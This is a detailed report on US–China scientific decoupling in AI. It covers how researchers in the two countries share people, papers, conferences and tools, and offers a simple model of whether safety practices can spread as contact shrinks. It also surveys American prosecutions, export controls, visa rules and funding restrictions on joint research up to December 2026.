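# US–China scientific decoupling and the shared base of AI research

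## What AI researchers in the two countries share

US–China scientific decoupling is the reduction of scientific ties between the United States and China, by government policy or by researchers' own choice. It affects many fields, and artificial intelligence (AI) is among the most contested. For decades, AI researchers in the two countries have earned degrees at the same universities, published in the same places and built on each other's software. Their shared research base consists of training and careers, papers, conferences, and code, datasets, models and chips. Both governments now restrict parts of it. Some people expect developers who share this base to end up handling the dangers of their systems in similar ways.

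Most contact is between people, universities and companies. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) point out in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that US and Chinese researchers collaborate more than researchers from any other pair of countries. The two governments began discussing AI late. It was first on the agenda of a meeting between the two presidents in 2023, and officials held dedicated talks on it in Geneva in May 2024.

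### Four layers

The shared base has four layers: people, papers, conferences and tools.

People carry knowledge between the two countries through degrees, visits and jobs. Damien Ma and his team at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, traced where researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had studied and later worked. According to EdexLive's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives*, they found 30 Chinese AI researchers working in the United States in 2025 for every researcher who had moved from the United States to China. The share of Chinese-origin researchers working in the United States had risen over three years. That share does not yet fully reflect the recent visa restrictions and cuts to research funding, because many of these people chose an American university or employer before those changes.

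Papers connect researchers through co-authorship, which requires them to work together, and through citation, which requires only that one group can read what another has published. For example, a team led by Kaiming He at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory introduced ResNet, short for "deep residual network", in 2015. A neural network passes data through a stack of processing steps. Very long stacks had been hard to train, and beyond a certain depth extra steps made the results worse. The team added shortcuts, so that each block of steps computes a function F(x) of its input x and then adds the input back, giving F(x) + x. The block therefore has to learn only a correction to its input, and where no correction helps, training can push F(x) towards zero and let the data through unchanged. As MacroPolo (2019) recounts, the team won two of the most important international image-recognition contests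 that year, and by 2017 the technique was a core part of AlphaGo Zero, the program from the London company DeepMind that became the world's best Go player by playing against itself. DeepMind could use the technique by reading the paper, without working with the Beijing team.

Conferences matter more in AI than in most sciences. Biologists and chemists normally publish in journals and go to conferences to discuss work in progress, but in AI, as in much of computer science, the conference paper is the finished publication. Researchers submit full papers by a fixed deadline, other researchers review them within a few months, and the organisers publish the accepted papers and invite the authors to present them. Universities and companies look at these papers when they hire. NeurIPS works this way, and groups from both countries submit papers and review for it.

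Even a few months is slow by the field's standards, so authors usually post a preprint, a free version put online before or during peer review. The ResNet preprint appeared in December 2015 and the conference paper the following June, by which time other groups were already using the method. Preprints suit AI because a reader who has the code and data can often try out a result within days, without waiting for peer review. Conferences are more exposed to politics than preprints are. Anyone with an internet connection can read a preprint, but attending a conference can depend on the host country's visa policy and the laws its organiser must follow. A researcher shut out by either may lose a publication as well as a trip.

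Tools are the code, datasets, models and chips that researchers build on. Many Chinese developers release open-weight models. Anyone can download the trained parameters (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), run the model on their own machines and modify it. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai among the important suppliers, and notes that open weights do not necessarily come with the training data. American companies offer such models to their own customers. Microsoft, for example, provides DeepSeek's R1 through its Azure cloud service, according to *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Chips mostly go the other way. The research firm IDC put Chinese makers' share of China's AI chip market at 41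 per cent in spring 2026 (The Decoder, *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*), which leaves more than half to foreign designs.

### How the ties grew

In 1978 the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping decided to send 3,000 students and scholars abroad every year, according to *Educational exchange has long enriched US-China relations* (Dong, 2019), an article in the state-owned China Daily. The first group reached the United States around 1 January 1979, when the two countries restored diplomatic relations. The South China Morning Post describes the group as 52 experts in science and technology, while Asia Society's *Deng Xiaoping* describes it as 50 students, "promising but poorly prepared".

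On 31 January 1979, Deng and President Jimmy Carter signed an agreement on cooperation in science and technology (USC US-China Institute, 1979). The 21st Century China Center at the University of California San Diego calls it the first major agreement between the United States and the People's Republic. It set a framework for separate accords in each field. A US letter of the same date, reproduced in *Visit of Vice Premier Deng of China* (American Presidency Project, 1979), made an existing understanding on the exchange of students and scholars part of those accords, so the agreement covered study abroad from the start.

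The two governments kept extending the agreement, including in January 2011. Much of the work under it had little to do with computing. Among the results after thirty years, the US State Department's *U.S.-China* (2009) highlights the posting of a Chinese public-health official at the headquarters of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta. The Quincy Institute's *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads*, a paper from a Washington think tank that favours continued cooperation, lists work on genomics, earthquake monitoring, energy efficiency and farm productivity.

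In AI the ties grew mainly through graduate schools and companies. A doctoral student in an American laboratory works for several years as a junior member of a professor's group and publishes with it. Graduates who went home to China often kept their American co-authors, and those who stayed became the professors and engineers whom later students sought out. That flow has since weakened: the number of Chinese students in the United States has fallen steadily in recent years, according to Chen (2026), in *Can science bridge the US-China trust gap?*

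In November 1998 Microsoft announced a research laboratory in Beijing, its first in Asia, and undertook to work closely with the Chinese government, local universities and research institutes (Microsoft 1998). It set up the laboratory next to Tsinghua University under Kai-Fu Lee, who later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. The laboratory, now Microsoft Research Asia, let Chinese computer scientists do internationally leading research without emigrating, and many of them moved on to other Chinese employers. Microsoft counts this network of former staff among its greatest contributions to Chinese research and development. The company has an interest in making this claim, but Lee's career and ResNet support it. The laboratory now also has sites in Shanghai, Hong Kong, Tokyo, Singapore and Vancouver, according to its *About us* page.

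Across all the sciences, the number of papers with authors at both US and Chinese institutions grew at double-digit yearly rates between 2005 and 2017, when it peaked at about 55,000 a year. The Quincy Institute reports that by 2017, more than a fifth of American papers with a foreign co-author had a Chinese one.

At the turn of the century, Chinese researchers contributed to less than 5 per cent of the world's scientific papers. Around 2020 China passed the United States as the largest producer, and by 2024 its share was 27 per cent. Volume is a poor measure of quality, but a *Nature* analysis of 2023 also put China ahead in the most-cited 1 per cent of papers. In 1979 Chinese visitors to American laboratories mostly came to learn. Today cutting ties deprives each country of work it would otherwise use, which is the Quincy Institute's main argument against cutting them wholesale.

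### Safety practice and the convergence argument

Safety practice is what a developer does to find and reduce serious risks from its models. It includes evaluations, red-teaming (in which testers try to make a model misbehave), published risk thresholds, safeguards and reporting. For example, a company may test before release whether a model gives real help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon, and add filters or delay the release if it does. A company may also publish which protections it will add once a model can, for example, break into well-defended networks without human help, and then report whether each new model has reached that threshold.

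Safety research, which produces papers and methods, is distinct from safety practice, because a developer in either country can read about a test without running it. American and Chinese researchers do a good deal of safety research together. Bucknall and colleagues show that China has been the largest foreign partner of American authors on AI safety since 2017, when it overtook the United Kingdom, although the Americans write a large majority of their safety papers without any foreign co-author.

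According to the convergence argument, developers in the United States and China will come to test and secure their models in similar ways, even where their governments have agreed on nothing, because they draw on the same research, including findings about risk and methods for dealing with it.

Safety practices take time to spread through the research base that the two countries share, and the base has to stay shared in the meantime. It is unclear whether the base is shrinking faster than safety practices can spread through it.

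### Timeline, 2018 to December 2026

- 2018: The US Justice Department launches the China Initiative, which it ends in 2022.
- May 2020: President Donald Trump suspends entry for Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to China's "military-civil fusion" strategy.
- 2020: China adds algorithms to its list of export-controlled technologies, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).
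- October 2022: The United States imposes its first round of export restrictions on advanced chips, a date given in Arab 48's *دبلوماسية الذكاء الاصطناعي ورقة صينية للضغط على أميركا* (2026).
- December 2024: The two governments renew the 1979 science agreement in revised form.
- March 2025: Chinese authorities reportedly advise AI executives not to travel to the United States, as The Decoder notes.
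- May 2026: Bloomberg reports that leading AI staff at private Chinese companies need official approval to travel abroad, in a story that also ran as The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*.
- 29 May 2026: The White House Office of Management and Budget proposes a ban on spending federal grants on collaboration with China and a range of other countries, as described by Zhang (2026), in *OMB Proposes Broad Restrictions on International Research*.
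- September 2026: Congress blocks that grants rule until 11 December, according to AIBS's *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule*, an appeal from a society of biologists.
- 15 September 2026: New Chinese exit and entry rules take effect that allow limits on travel on grounds of technology security, according to the Taiwanese journalist 吳 (2026), in *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批*.
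- 28 September 2026: Bloomberg reports that travel approval now extends to some families, as relayed by the Korean journalist 정 (2026), in *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한*.
- 16 October 2026: China proposes export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some model weights, and requires exporters to register at once, as explained in ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).
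- 27 October 2026: A US Energy Department notice sets out an order to remove DeepSeek products from the systems of federal civilian agencies, according to Global Times.
- 15 November 2026: The US Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), announces a rule on remote access to advanced chips. It takes effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).
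- 11 December 2026: The congressional block on the grants rule expires. Other federal agencies had by then proposed similar rules of their own, as reported in Inside Higher Ed's *Coalition Warns Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules* (2026).

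## How contact could spread safety practice

The convergence argument has four steps. A research group publishes a method for finding or reducing a risk. Other groups reproduce it. Reviewers, co-authors and employers come to expect it. Developers then make it part of how they build and release models. A practice can stall at any step.

If a Californian laboratory publishes a test of whether an AI model can help with biological weapons, a group at a Beijing company can read the preprint the same day without contacting the laboratory. To reproduce the test, the group needs the questions, the scoring rules and some idea of which scores are worrying. If the paper leaves out much of this, the group has to talk to someone who has run the test. The expectation that developers run such tests grows among people who review each other's papers, write papers together and hire each other's students. Reviewers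 need not meet authors, but both have to take part in the same conference. The company can adopt the test without foreign contact if somebody there knows how to run it and the managers want the result.

Even useful practices can take years to spread. Ryan and Gross found in 1943 that Iowa farmers took more than ten years to adopt hybrid seed corn, and that most at first planted it on only part of their land. Everett Rogers, the sociologist who made research on the diffusion of innovations widely known in the 1960s, divided adoption into knowledge, persuasion, decision, implementation and confirmation. A public paper can give anyone the knowledge, but help from people who already use an innovation makes the later stages easier, especially when it demands a lot of skill.

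### What papers leave out

Skill of this sort is often tacit. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) defines tacit knowledge as knowledge or abilities that scientists can pass on by personal contact but have not put, or cannot put, into formulae, diagrams or written instructions. The idea comes from the physical chemist Michael Polanyi. The British sociologist Harry Collins has studied how such knowledge moves between laboratories.

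In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) traced how seven British laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory announced in 1970. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone, although several had tried. The successful builders had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or hired someone who had worked in one. Four of the twelve main transfers of know-how that he mapped involved a person moving for a long period.

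Collins explains in Physics Today's *Q&A* why lasers built from the circuit diagram alone failed. The diagram showed a capacitor joined to the top electrode. Capacitors are heavy, so builders stood it on the bench. This made the lead to the electrode too long, and its inductance (its opposition to a sudden change in current) was too high for the laser to work. Anyone who had visited a working laser knew to build a metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode.

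The sapphire case resembles the US–China case more closely because it involved scientists on two sides of a political divide. For about twenty years, a team at Moscow State University had claimed that vibrating sapphire crystals lose energy extremely slowly. Physicists express this as a quality factor, Q, and the Russians reported values up to 4 × 10^8 at room temperature. Until the summer of 1999, no laboratory elsewhere had measured a Q above about 5 × 10^7, and some Western physicists doubted the claim. A group from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow in 1998. One of the Russians then worked in Glasgow for a week and returned the next year, and in June 1999 the Glasgow group measured a Q above 10^8. One of its members soon repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

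Collins attributes at least part of the delay to missing tacit knowledge. The Russians hung each crystal in a loop of fine silk thread with a little grease on it, and there are no words for exactly how much. They also kept making tiny adjustments for days, whereas the Glasgow group would have accepted the first steady reading. The visits built trust as well. After a few days in Moscow, the Glasgow physicists believed the result, and they kept trying through months of failure. An AI developer might likewise try to reproduce a rival's alarming test result only if it had some confidence in the people who reported it.

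Some of the knowledge that researchers share through contact could have gone into a paper, but authors hide details, run out of space, or fail to realise what readers need to know. They are likely to omit details of tests for dangerous capabilities deliberately because, as Bucknall and colleagues point out, evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks can involve information sensitive to national security. Meeting in person does not always help. The British laser laboratories that saw each other as competitors let visitors look round, but some only answered questions and volunteered nothing. The most open British laboratory was a government one, so far ahead that it had little to fear from the rest. Competing AI companies may have more to lose, and if so, researchers would learn less from visits between them than from visits between universities.

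The number of close ties is also not a good guide to which ideas pass between groups. Collins draws on the sociologist Mark Granovetter's argument that when only one link connects two groups, it will be weak, between acquaintances rather than close colleagues. Such links can bring new ideas into a community. Researchers often forget them when they answer questionnaires, and a count of joint papers would miss most of them.

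AI researchers probably depend less on visits than laser builders did, because much of their craft ends up in code. In *What Papers Don't Tell You*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the detail missing from papers a machine can recover. The team, mostly from Chinese universities but with members at Alibaba and Boston University, built an AI agent that reads a machine learning paper and writes a working program for it. The agent takes code from related papers that the target paper cites. It runs its own attempt, corrects it using the error messages and results, and then looks for practices shared by groups of similar papers. On 40 recent papers, without any visits, its programs' performance differed from that of the original code by about 10 per cent on average. But the agent relies on code released by other groups, so it would do worse in a field that kept code private.

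Safety practice also includes judgements that no program contains. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), a paper on tacit knowledge and AI-generated science, summarises Collins's later work as distinguishing knowledge that is tacit only for contingent reasons, and can become explicit, from collective knowledge, which is embedded in a society and harder to make explicit. Deciding that a test score is bad enough to delay a launch may well depend on collective knowledge. A company can copy a risk threshold from a published document, but its staff will not learn from it how people elsewhere argue over a borderline result. According to *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025), an economics paper, people acquire this sort of expertise by working with more experienced colleagues, and novices work in exchange for the teaching. Doctoral students in American laboratories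 do much the same.

### When contact shrinks too fast

A simple model can make precise the claim that the shared base is shrinking "faster" than safety practice spreads. The model is this report's own illustration. Nobody has measured its parameters, and its results are not forecasts.

Let S be the share of Chinese developers that use a practice, k the initial yearly rate at which contact spreads it, and δ (delta) the yearly rate at which contact decays. Then

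dS/dt = k·e^(−δt)·S·(1−S)

The product S·(1−S) is small when few developers use the practice, because there are few to learn from, and small again when nearly all do, because few remain to learn. Dividing both sides by it and integrating from time 0 to time t gives

logit(S(t)) = logit(S0) + (k/δ)·(1 − e^(−δt))

Here S0 is the starting share, and logit(S) means ln(S/(1−S)), the natural logarithm of the odds. As time passes, e^(−δt) shrinks to nothing, which leaves the limit:

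logit(S∞) = logit(S0) + k/δ

The final share therefore depends only on the starting share and on the ratio k/δ. Take a practice that 10 per cent of developers use at the start, with k = 0.5:

| Decay rate δ | Contact halves every | k/δ | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.9 years | 5.0 | 94% |
| 0.2 | 3.5 years | 2.5 | 58% |
| 0.3 | 2.3 years | 1.7 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 1.4 years | 1.0 | 23% |

For a majority to adopt the practice, k/δ has to exceed ln 9, or about 2.2. At k = 0.5, this means contact must take at least about three years to halve. If it halves sooner, contact shrinks too fast for most developers to ever adopt the practice. The threshold is lower when the practice is already more common. With a starting share of 30 per cent, k/δ only has to exceed about 0.85.

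The equation is pessimistic in assuming that all spread depends on contact that decays, since Chinese developers can keep learning from each other after their foreign ties have gone. If even a small part of k comes from contact within China and does not decay, the practice eventually reaches everyone.

Public papers have a similar effect. Let p be the share of the remaining non-users who adopt the practice each year from papers alone:

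dS/dt = p·(1−S) + k·e^(−δt)·S·(1−S)

Once contact has ended, the second term is zero, but the first stays positive until every developer has adopted the practice, so S keeps rising towards 1. In the table's last row, contact alone leaves the practice at 23 per cent. With p = 0.03 added, it passes 50 per cent after about 12 years, and with p = 0.01, after about 41 years. Marketing researchers who fit this kind of equation (without the decay) to sales of new products typically find a p between 0.01 and 0.03 and a k between 0.3 and 0.5, though a safety test may spread quite differently from a consumer product. While papers stay open, losing contact delays the spread but does not limit how far it goes. Delays of this length would still matter a great deal in a field where developers replace their models within a year or so. Restrictions on publishing methods or code would also lower p.

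### Three objections

Critics of cooperation reply that the shared base spreads capability methods as readily as safety methods. ResNet, for example, improved image recognition and had nothing to do with safety. Some methods serve both purposes. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train it towards the ones those people prefer. This can make a model both less harmful and more useful. Capability methods may also spread more easily than safety methods. Rogers found that people adopt innovations sooner when they can see the benefit and try them out first. A faster way to train a model meets both conditions, but the benefit of a safety test is often hard to see because it is the absence of an accident.

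Researchers can partly answer this objection by choosing what to work on together. Bucknall and colleagues judge that rivals would find it less difficult to cooperate on verification research (ways to check claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into its training) and common protocols than on shared infrastructure or evaluations. As a Cold War precedent, they cite the United States giving the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations, in the early 1960s. Early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive facts about the weapons. But the objection still partly holds, because evaluations are central to safety practice and are among the harder areas for cooperation. It is a weaker argument for cutting contact, because capability methods would still spread between the two countries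 through papers and open-weight models.

A second difficulty is that knowing how to run a test doesn't give a company a reason to run it, particularly if a bad result would delay a product. Health workers spent two years trying to persuade villagers in Los Molinos, Peru, to boil their drinking water, but largely failed, partly because the villagers thought boiled water was for the sick. In the model, a lack of motive caps S. If only 60 per cent of developers have any reason to adopt a practice, neither contact nor papers will spread it beyond that 60 per cent.

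Defenders of the convergence argument can say that its third step supplies a motive, since researchers want to publish and be hired. That pressure is real, but it acts mainly on careers, and a reviewer who can reject a paper has no power over a product launch. Chinese developers may also have their own reasons to test for risks. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) analyzed 44 American and Chinese documents line by line, including laws, company white papers and papers that accompanied new models. They found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. A company that names a risk has some reason to test for it. But naming a risk is easy, and the documents, which the team collected in April 2024, are evidence of stated concern rather than of testing.

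Rivals might also reach the same practice independently. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes a secret American experiment in which three young physicists, new to nuclear weapons, designed one using only unclassified information. Collins's own cases include independent successes. A British and a French laboratory were at most six months behind the Canadians in building an improved TEA laser, and an Australian group reported in July 1999 that it had reproduced the sapphire result on its own.

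Working alone can take a long time, however. The Australians succeeded about twenty years after the first Russian claims. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that if weapons designers left no successors, a country that resumed the work would partly have to reinvent the weapons rather than copy them. Where independent discovery is quick, decoupling harms safety less, and the constant p can represent both independent discovery and learning from papers.

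Independent discovery also makes the evidence harder to interpret, because two developers may have similar practices without having learned from each other. The overlap that Siddiqui and colleagues found could have arisen through contact or independently. The evidence for contact would be stronger if a practice appeared first at the Chinese developers with the most foreign ties, or if Chinese and foreign developers shared incidental details, such as the same test questions, that separate teams would be unlikely to choose. It would also be stronger if adoption slowed after particular ties broke.

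## American restrictions on joint research

American law still lets researchers read work from China, cite it and publish with Chinese co-authors. Since 2018 the US government has prosecuted academics for hiding Chinese ties and restricted the money, equipment and visas that joint work depends on. In the diffusion model, these measures mostly reduce k, the spread of a practice through contact, and have little effect on p, its spread through papers.

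### Prosecutions and disclosure inquiries

Attorney General Jeff Sessions launched the China Initiative in November 2018. *Racial Profiling Among Scientists of Chinese Descent*, a survey report by Lee and Li for an organisation of prominent Chinese Americans, quotes the Justice Department's aims, which were to prosecute trade secret theft, hacking and economic espionage, to protect critical infrastructure from risks in foreign investment and supply chains, and to counter covert influence on the public and policymakers. Sessions also asked for a strategy for dealing with researchers in universities and laboratories who might pass technology to China.

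The academic cases usually concerned disclosure forms. A scientist who applies for a federal grant has to disclose other jobs and sources of money. If the scientist leaves out a paid post at a Chinese university, prosecutors can charge a false statement to the government, or wire fraud on the theory that the scientist obtained the grant by deception. Neither charge requires proof that any secret reached China.

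The department never defined which cases belonged to the programme, so outsiders had to compile their own lists. MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases at the end of 2021. Only 19 included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, the main federal law against trade secret theft. Another 23 concerned "research integrity", mostly undisclosed ties. Courts had convicted about a quarter of the defendants.

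Several of the best-known academic prosecutions failed. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, in January 2022. A judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee after a jury could not reach a verdict. A jury convicted Feng Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, on four counts, but the trial judge threw out three and an appeal court reversed the fourth in 2024. But prosecutors did convict Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, of lying to investigators about his part in a Chinese recruitment programme and failing to report income from it. He served two days in jail and six months of house arrest.

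Matthew Olsen, the head of the department's national security division, ended the programme in February 2022. He said he had found no prosecution that rested on bias, but that grouping the cases under one name had helped create a perception that the department held people with ties to China to a different standard. Prosecutors could still bring such cases, though Olsen wanted them to consider first whether a civil or administrative remedy would be enough. In September 2024 the House of Representatives voted 237 to 180 to set up a similar programme, a "CCP Initiative" named after the Chinese Communist Party, but the Senate never voted on the bill.

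The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, began a separate administrative process in 2018 that involved no public charges or trials. Its staff looked for foreign posts and grants that scientists had acknowledged in their papers but left off their NIH forms. The agency then wrote to the university, which legally holds the grant, and asked it to investigate the scientist. The university could clear, discipline or dismiss the scientist, and NIH could ask for money back or insist that someone else lead the project. The journal *Science* reported in March 2023 that NIH had raised concerns about 246 scientists, 103 of whom had lost their jobs, far more than the number of academics the Justice Department convicted. Economists have since used the timing of these investigations to estimate their effect on research.

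NIH funds little mainstream AI research. The National Science Foundation (NSF) funds much more, and its inspector general investigates similar failures to disclose. The House Select Committee on the CCP released more than 700 pages of the inspector general's records with *How to Stop China's Theft of Taxpayer-Funded Research* (2026). The records document undisclosed Chinese appointments and pay, some spanning several years and several grants. Universities can be liable too. Ohio State University agreed in August 2026 to pay $2.1 million to settle civil allegations that it had failed to disclose employees' Chinese affiliations on NASA and NSF projects, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon*.

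### Export controls and the publication exemption

The Commerce Department's Entity List bars anyone from supplying a listed organisation with goods, software or technology that fall under US export rules, unless the department grants a licence. For most Chinese universities on the list, this includes ordinary goods such as laptops. The list does not forbid Americans to talk to a listed organisation's staff or write papers with them. It includes the Harbin Institute of Technology and, since early 2025, the model developer Z.ai and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

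Americans must freeze the property of anyone on the Treasury's SDN list and may not trade with them or provide them with services without permission. An exemption covers information that already exists, but helping someone on the list produce new material can count as a service. Chinese universities that do defence work are generally on the Entity List, not the SDN list, so a conference that confuses the two may turn away authors whose papers it could lawfully publish.

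Export rules do not cover published information, or technology and software that come out of "fundamental research" and that the researchers intend to publish. Research counts as fundamental if scientists in the field ordinarily publish and share such results, and the researchers have not accepted limits on publication for commercial or national security reasons. The principle goes back to President Ronald Reagan's 1985 directive, under which the government should classify research it wants to protect and leave the rest open.

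The exemption covers the results of open research but not everything that goes into it. If a company lends a laboratory confidential design data for an infrared sensor, those data may remain controlled even if the laboratory plans to publish its findings. Showing them to a Chinese doctoral student in Boston can require a licence, because the rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". The student can usually run experiments on the university's AI chips, since using a chip does not reveal how to make one.

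Suppose that a professor of machine learning in Texas wants to work with a co-author at the Harbin Institute of Technology. In late 2026 the position is roughly as follows:

| What the professor wants to do | May the professor do it? |
|---|---|
| Read, cite or review the co-author's papers | Yes |
| Write a paper together for open publication, without federal money | Yes |
| Email unpublished code or results from that project | Yes, if they are fundamental research that both intend to publish |
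| Send a laptop, a chip or a laboratory instrument | Only with a licence |
| Pass on a company's confidential technical data | Only with a licence, if the data fall under export rules |
| Use a Pentagon grant for the joint work | No, if the university is on the Pentagon's prohibited lists |
| Use an NSF grant for the joint work | Not once NSF's planned policy starts |

The Entity List alone does not stop an American professor from writing a paper with a researcher at a listed institution. But separate rules forbid Americans to support certain weapons and military-intelligence work even when they export nothing, and a university's own rules may be stricter than the law.

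### The chip rules

Since October 2022, BIS, the export-control bureau, has required licences for sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. The rule's main measure is total processing performance, the trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. The limit is 4,800. Nvidia's A100 does 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 4,992, just above the limit. At first the rule applied only to chips that could also exchange data with other chips very quickly, so Nvidia sold China the A800, a version of the A100 with slower links. In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed condition and added a test of performance per unit of chip area.

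BIS has since loosened some of its controls and tightened others. In January 2026 it replaced its presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, which scores roughly 15,800, more than three times the original limit. The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 tightened controls on remote access, in which a customer rents computing power over the internet without any chip crossing a border. None of these rules stops a Chinese group from reading about a safety test, but a group that lacks chips may find it harder to reproduce the test on a large model.

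### Visas and the science agreement

President Trump's proclamation of May 2020 bars Chinese citizens from entering as graduate students or researchers on student or exchange visas if they have studied at, worked for or taken money from an organisation that supports China's "military-civil fusion strategy". The term refers to China's efforts to acquire foreign technology for military use. Undergraduates are exempt. The government has published no list of these organisations, so applicants cannot be sure in advance whether the ban applies to them. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated in 2021 that the ban could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 graduate students a year. Because the ban depends mainly on an applicant's past institution, a graduate of a defence university may be unable to join an American AI safety group unless officials exempt the field.

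President Joe Biden kept the proclamation in force. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with Communist Party connections or in critical fields. Within weeks, Trump said Chinese students were welcome, and in August he spoke of admitting 600,000. That month his administration proposed limiting foreign students' initial stays to four years. Many doctorates take longer, so those students would have to apply for an extension to finish. Students choosing a doctoral programme have to guess what the policy will be five or six years later, and they may remain wary even after a restriction is reversed and they can get visas again.

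The two governments let the 1979 science agreement lapse in August 2024 after two short extensions. When they renewed it that December for five years, they limited it to basic research and excluded critical and emerging technologies, which include AI. They also added terms on researchers' safety and data access. University and company researchers never needed the agreement to work together, so the new limits do not bar them from doing so. But government agencies no longer have a ready framework for joint AI projects, including projects on AI safety.

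### Conditions on federal money

Funding conditions are now the most direct American limit on joint research. Since 2011, Congress has barred NASA from spending money on bilateral work with China. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 required institutions with NSF grants to report foreign payments and created a research security office at NSF. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Securing American Innovation by Improving Research Security*, a think-tank paper that favours tighter rules, describes both provisions.

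The Pentagon restricts joint research mainly through the Section 1286 list, named after a section of a 2018 defence law, which identifies foreign institutions it considers likely to misappropriate American research. The July 2026 edition lists 130 institutions in China, Russia and Iran, more than two-thirds of them Chinese, according to *Pentagon Orders Universities to Cut Ties With Chinese Military*, an article from the conservative advocacy group AMAC. The defence act for fiscal year 2025 barred Pentagon funding for universities that do fundamental research with listed institutions. Congress continued the limits in section 215 of the next year's act. *NDAA 2026 Provisions of Note*, from the Association of American Universities (AAU), describes that section as a bar on funding where an individual receives support from a listed entity. The AAU, which represents leading research universities,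 had asked for the section.

In March 2026 the Pentagon tightened its guidance on research funding. The guidance, as quoted by Michigan State University, bars the use of funds for fundamental research in collaboration with any entity on the Pentagon's prohibited lists, or with equipment from one. The ban also covers those entities' employees. In August the Pentagon ordered 30 universities to review their foreign ties or risk losing federal funding, as Peck (2026) describes in *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order*.

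The Pentagon claims more than 80 "termination-related actions" in a statement reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Announces Research Security Mitigation Results From Academic Institutions*. Some were precautionary and involved organisations that are not on the list. In *Moolenaar* (2026), the Select Committee on the CCP described these actions as the end of more than 80 collaborations. But not all the ties were research projects; the University of North Carolina, for example, ended a study-abroad programme with Fudan University in Shanghai, according to AMAC. The Pentagon gave no breakdown by field, so it is unclear from the total how much AI research stopped. The precautionary cuts suggest that universities will give up lawful ties when their funding is at stake.

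NSF's planned policy could affect AI more. In a letter of 8 July 2026, NSF announced that it would no longer fund collaboration with organisations on 12 government lists, according to Ohio State University, which takes the number from the letter's appendix. The University of Southern California (USC, 2026) advises its staff that the ban would also cover collaboration with the organisations' employees, and that the leading researchers on a grant could not hold posts at these organisations. NSF intends to start the policy during fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026.

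One of the lists is the Pentagon's register of "Chinese military companies", according to *NSF's China Entity Ban Risks Undermining Scientific Collaboration* (2026), from the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily. The Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu, which both develop major AI models, on 8 June 2026, according to The Legal 500's *The Double Helix Bind* (2026). Once the policy applies, an American professor could not use an NSF grant to write a paper with their researchers, as authors at Boston University and Alibaba did in *What Papers Don't Tell You*. The professor could still download and study Alibaba's open-weight models.

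Universities have strong reasons to be careful. The University of Kentucky's *Forthcoming NSF Research Security Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities* puts the university's NSF funding at $37.3 million in fiscal year 2026. Lawyers at Steptoe, in *New NSF Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks*, expect new certification requirements and warn of liability under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses from those who knowingly make false claims for federal money. A university that wrongly permits a joint paper may therefore lose far more than it could gain from it. The White House's proposed grants rule would go further by covering China as a country instead of particular institutions.

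### The Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced S. 4525, the *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), on 14 May 2026. It would forbid using federal research awards to collaborate with an entity on a US government restricted list, or with "an individual associated with such an entity". The lists include the Entity List, the SDN list, the Section 1286 list, the register of Chinese military companies, and any similar list that the president or certain cabinet members draw up later.

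The bill defines collaboration as any activity within a federally funded award. Its examples include joint projects, co-authorship, sharing data or software, exchanging staff and supervising students together. The law firm Choate considers this much broader than present law because it covers routine academic work (*Proposed SIRA Act May Signal Expanded Restrictions on Foreign Research Collaborations*, 2026). A paper written entirely outside a federal award would remain legal, but such work would be hard to separate from funded work in a laboratory where federal grants pay for the students and computers.

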